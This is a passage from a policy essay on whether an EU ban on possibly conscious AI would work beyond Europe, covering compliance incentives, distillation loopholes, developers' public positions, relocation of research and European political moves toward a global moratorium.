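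Whether compliance would cost more than this depends on why an AI system would be conscious. The table applies Bradford's conditions to three possible reasons, leaving out strictness because a ban always satisfies it.

| | Consciousness is easy to leave out | Consciousness comes with abilities customers want | Research that nobody will sell in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the EU market large enough? | Yes | Probably not | Irrelevant |
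| Can the EU enforce the rule? | Yes, if it names a technical feature | Harder, because companies gain by hiding the feature | Only in European laboratories |
| Can the target move away? | No, customers stay | No, customers stay | Yes |
| Can companies split their conduct? | Only at a high cost, if training fixes the feature | Yes, and the cost is worth paying | They have no European product to change |
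| Likely response | Comply everywhere | Sell a weaker model in Europe, or leave | Continue abroad; stop or move in Europe |

### If consciousness is easy to leave out

Some features might make a model conscious without making it much more useful. An example would be a lasting representation of itself that developers added for convenience and could replace with something simpler. A ban on selling models with that feature would cost companies little, and foreign customers would barely notice the change.

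If a banned feature depends on training, a second version of the model would be expensive, so a company would probably leave the feature out for everyone. If the company could add the feature after training, for instance as software that gives the model a permanent memory, it could do so only for customers outside the EU.

Suppose that companies with European customers carry out 80% of the risky work outside the EU, and that the ban stops three quarters of this work. Then f is 60%, and if half of the EU's own activity moves abroad, the ban removes about 60% of the world total. These figures are invented, but they show that, under favourable conditions, an EU ban could achieve much of what a global moratorium would. The remaining 40% could still be enough for a suffering explosion.

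A ban is also least necessary in this case. Companies that can avoid the risk cheaply might agree to do so without a law, especially since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A law would still help by binding any company that refused.

### If consciousness comes with abilities customers want

Consciousness might instead come with the abilities that make AI valuable, such as planning over long periods or learning from a single mistake. A ban would then force companies to sell a worse product. If selling a model without these abilities cut a company's foreign profit by a third, complying everywhere would cost the company much more than the European market is worth.

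The company would sell a weaker model in Europe if European sales covered the cost of a second version. Otherwise, it would leave the European market. Competition makes it even less likely to comply everywhere, because it would lose business in America and Asia if a rival with few European customers kept the better model. The EU could keep possibly conscious systems away from Europeans, but Metzinger wanted to protect the systems themselves.

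Scientists disagree about which case is more realistic. According to global workspace theory, consciousness arises when a system makes selected information available to all its parts at once. Sharing information this way could help a machine solve problems, so developers would have a reason to build machines that do it. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and ordinary digital computers have almost none, whatever program they run. Developers could then avoid the danger by not using certain brain-like chips, which few of them use anyway. An EU ban would work far better if integrated information theory is right, but in that case today's models are not a problem.

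### If nobody plans to sell it in Europe

A university in Japan or a military laboratory in the United States does not need European customers. Clearview AI had no European customers to lose, and it ignored several European regulators. A laboratory outside the EU that the ban does not cover has less reason than Clearview did to pay attention to it.

The direct effect could be larger for research on artificial consciousness than for commercial models. The experiments may need little computing power, so the EU's 5% share of computing capacity is a poor guide to its share of this research. If Europe hosts a fifth of the work and half of that moves abroad, the ban stops the other half, or 10% of the world total. Academics are also harder to relocate than training runs. To move, a research group needs a new employer, new grants and visas, and some members will stay behind. But a project with partners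 abroad can continue without its European members, and published methods are available everywhere.

### A rule about how a model was trained

The EU could bar models from its market because of how developers trained them, much as it bars cosmetics that rely on new animal tests. The rule would apply wherever the training took place, so a developer in California would have to decide before training whether it wanted to sell the model in Europe.

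Such a rule would apply sooner than a ban on finished products, but companies would make the same calculation. A company would follow the rule everywhere if the excluded training methods were worth little to it, and would otherwise train a second model.

The second model could cost less than the first. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A company could train an excluded model in America and use its answers to train a lawful one for Europe. To prevent this, an AI rule would have to forbid training on an excluded model's output, just as the cosmetics rules stop companies from relying on foreign animal tests. Inspectors would find breaches hard to detect, since training data contains billions of documents and many texts on the web now come from AI.

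A harsher rule would bar any developer that trained a possibly conscious system, even for private research, from selling anything in the EU. Only this version would put pressure on internal research at companies such as Google and OpenAI. It would also punish conduct that has no connection to what Europeans buy. The seal case left unclear whether WTO rules allow that, and the same doubt would arise under the separate WTO agreement that covers most AI services.

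Enforcement would depend on the company's own records or on employees who reported it.

### What the developers have said

No leading developer is known to have publicly said it wants to build a conscious machine. The leading developers' public positions differ mainly on whether they could build one by accident.

Of the AI developers, Anthropic takes the possibility that AI has moral status most seriously. It began a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it treats the model's moral status as deeply uncertain and accepts that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic continues because it expects others to build powerful AI anyway and thinks it better for developers concerned about safety to be among the leaders, which is the leakage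 argument applied to a single company. A global moratorium would remove this reason for continuing, but an EU ban would not, because competitors outside the EU would remain.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, and has since said that only biological beings can be conscious. A company that held this view could support a ban on chatbots that claim to have feelings, but would insist that a ban on conscious AI did not apply to its products.

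OpenAI has been more cautious about the underlying question. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that developers could deliberately make a model seem conscious, but that OpenAI would not want to release such a model. In 2022, Google called an engineer's claim that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient "wholly unfounded".

None of these statements commits a company to stop training a model that might be conscious, and each company could tell a regulator that it did not intend to create one.

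### Would the research move?

Metzinger himself sees relocation as a main weakness of regional rules, and compares it to companies and trusts moving money to avoid tax. He thinks safety standards for AI research work only if every country taking part in the research accepts them.

The comparison with tax also shows the limits of the argument. Many companies still pay tax in countries with high rates because they need the workers, customers or courts there. European AI researchers have similar ties. But a training run is quick and cheap to move, more like a company's bank account than its factory.

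Relocation could also make the harm worse. Suppose each unit of activity that moves causes k times as much suffering as it did in Europe. The direct effect of the ban is then s(1 − λk) instead of s(1 − λ). If half the activity moves and k is 2, the ban prevents no suffering on net, and if more than half moves, the ban increases suffering.

There is little reason to think that k is so high today. EU law does not protect possibly conscious machines, so a laboratory that leaves Europe does not escape any welfare rules. The larger danger is that a company that trains its models in a country with weak reporting rules may stop publishing what it learns about them, which would make outsiders less likely to notice a problem.

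Metzinger still wants the EU to begin with its own territory, but as a first step towards a global ban, not a replacement for one.

### The case for acting first

One advantage of an early EU ban is that it would give other countries a legal text to examine. Nobody has yet written a workable legal definition of AI that might be conscious, and negotiators of a global moratorium would find it hard to write one while arguing about everything else. If the EU had tried a definition for several years, they would know which parts companies had evaded and which had stopped harmless research. Drafters readily reuse existing text, as Kazakhstan's copy of the social scoring ban shows. Negotiators could also learn from an EU law that failed in court, though the failure might discredit the idea of a ban.

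A ban could also make the practice less respectable, as the EU's seal ban did even for products that remained legal. This matters most for research that never reaches a market, because scientists care about their reputations, and journals and funding bodies can refuse work they consider unethical. Metzinger points to influenza researchers, who in January 2012 voluntarily paused experiments that made bird flu spread more easily. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. However, they belonged to a small field with little commercial pressure, and they resumed once they thought governments had had time to respond. A norm might restrain a few university laboratories in the same way, but it is much less likely to restrain companies that deny their models are conscious.

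Campaigners also argue that Europe has power over suppliers. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes a meeting in Brussels in February 2026, where the group's head, Maxime Fournes, asked members of the European Parliament to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. He pointed out that the most advanced AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use optics from Germany's Carl Zeiss. Nobody can train a leading model without such chips, so Europe has leverage even over developers who sell nothing there.

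Restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines would be a very imprecise way to stop conscious AI. The same machines make chips for phones and medical research, and chipmakers already own many of them. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on ASML's export licences, and the US government also has leverage because ASML needs American components. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution that hosting an activity or a company's headquarters does not by itself give a government control over the activity.

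Controls on hardware can also be evaded. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is equivalent to about a third of China's total computing power. Europe's suppliers could help enforce an agreement that the main powers had accepted, for example by selling only to chipmakers whose customers allow inspections, but they could hardly impose one on the United States.

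Fournes also offers the Paris climate agreement and the GDPR as precedents for acting without the United States, but neither fits well. American negotiators helped to write the Paris agreement, although the United States has since left it twice. Partial membership is also useful there because every tonne of emissions adds to the harm. It would be similarly useful for conscious AI only if one developer could not undo the others' restraint through copying. The GDPR led many countries to change their laws, but most American websites in Frankenreiter's study gave its rights only to Europeans.

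His argument about timing is more persuasive. A future American government might be more willing to negotiate, and an EU text would then be ready. A government that had to start from nothing might miss its chance.

### Europe's bargaining position

An existing ban would show that the EU was serious about a treaty, and European laboratories would lose nothing more if the EU joined one. But in arms control, each side agrees to stop something in return for the other side's promise to stop, and an EU that had already banned the work could no longer offer to end it. That offer would have been modest, though, because the EU hosts so little of the world's advanced AI training.

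Access to European customers gives the EU better leverage. In September 2026 the EU insisted that AI companies prove they comply with its safety rules if they want to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The threat of losing that access puts more pressure on a company that wants to sell an AI model in Europe than on the American government, which can withhold the model.

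In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export-control decision. All users lost access, and the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had been cut off abruptly, with no European say in the decision and no means of appeal. The American side also knows that if Europe depends on American models, shutting them out of the EU hurts European businesses too.

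Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports the same doubt among members of the European Parliament. Sceptics of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's plans noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

### What European politicians have asked for

Some European politicians already think that EU law alone is not enough. In September 2025 Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and the Green member Sergey Lagodinsky signed an international call for red lines on AI. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported it. The signatories welcomed the AI Act but warned that a patchwork of national and EU rules could not control a technology that crosses borders. They wanted governments to agree on binding limits by the end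 of 2026, with an independent body to implement them.

They mentioned existing international limits on human cloning as a precedent, which is the closest parallel to Metzinger's proposal. But the prohibitions they suggested covered AI that launches nuclear attacks, conducts mass surveillance or impersonates people, not conscious AI.

Support for some kind of international control grew in 2026. At the February meeting with PauseAI, the Green member Saskia Bricmont said political momentum was gathering "towards a moratorium on AI development". In Geneva in July, the EU spoke on behalf of its member states at the first meeting of all United Nations members specifically on AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). On 16 September, von der Leyen told Parliament that she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support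 their efforts "to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

Six days later, the leaders or ministers of 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory tests before companies release advanced models. Among other requests, they asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign, and neither did France, so even the EU's own governments were not united.

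*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes an October debate in which Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China. The German conservative Axel Voss wanted international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members agreed much less about rules within the EU. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had helped negotiate the Digital Omnibus, argued that Europe could shape global rules only if it also led in developing AI. A ban on European research would make it harder for Europe to lead.

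Parliament adopted a resolution on 12 November by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The resolution has no legal force, and most of it concerns the use of AI in elections and public institutions.

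Europe already has one international treaty on AI to build on. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Parliament backed the Council of Europe's convention by 455 votes to 101. The convention requires its members to assess the need for a moratorium or ban only for uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A machine's suffering does not directly raise any of these concerns. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has separately warned that a very powerful AI might "develop its own consciousness and escape human control", but it was concerned about the danger to people.

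The main obstacle to a global moratorium is outside Europe. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in February 2026 that the American government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. But the United States and China together have received about 82% of the computing power added since 2022, compared with the EU's 5%. If both countries banned an activity, most of the work could not move elsewhere, because all other countries together have too little capacity. Other countries could easily absorb the work displaced by an EU ban.

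Even those two governments would have trouble checking each other's compliance. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on conscious AI could count chips and monitor electricity use, which would reveal a large training run but not whether the resulting model felt anything. They would probably miss a small laboratory.
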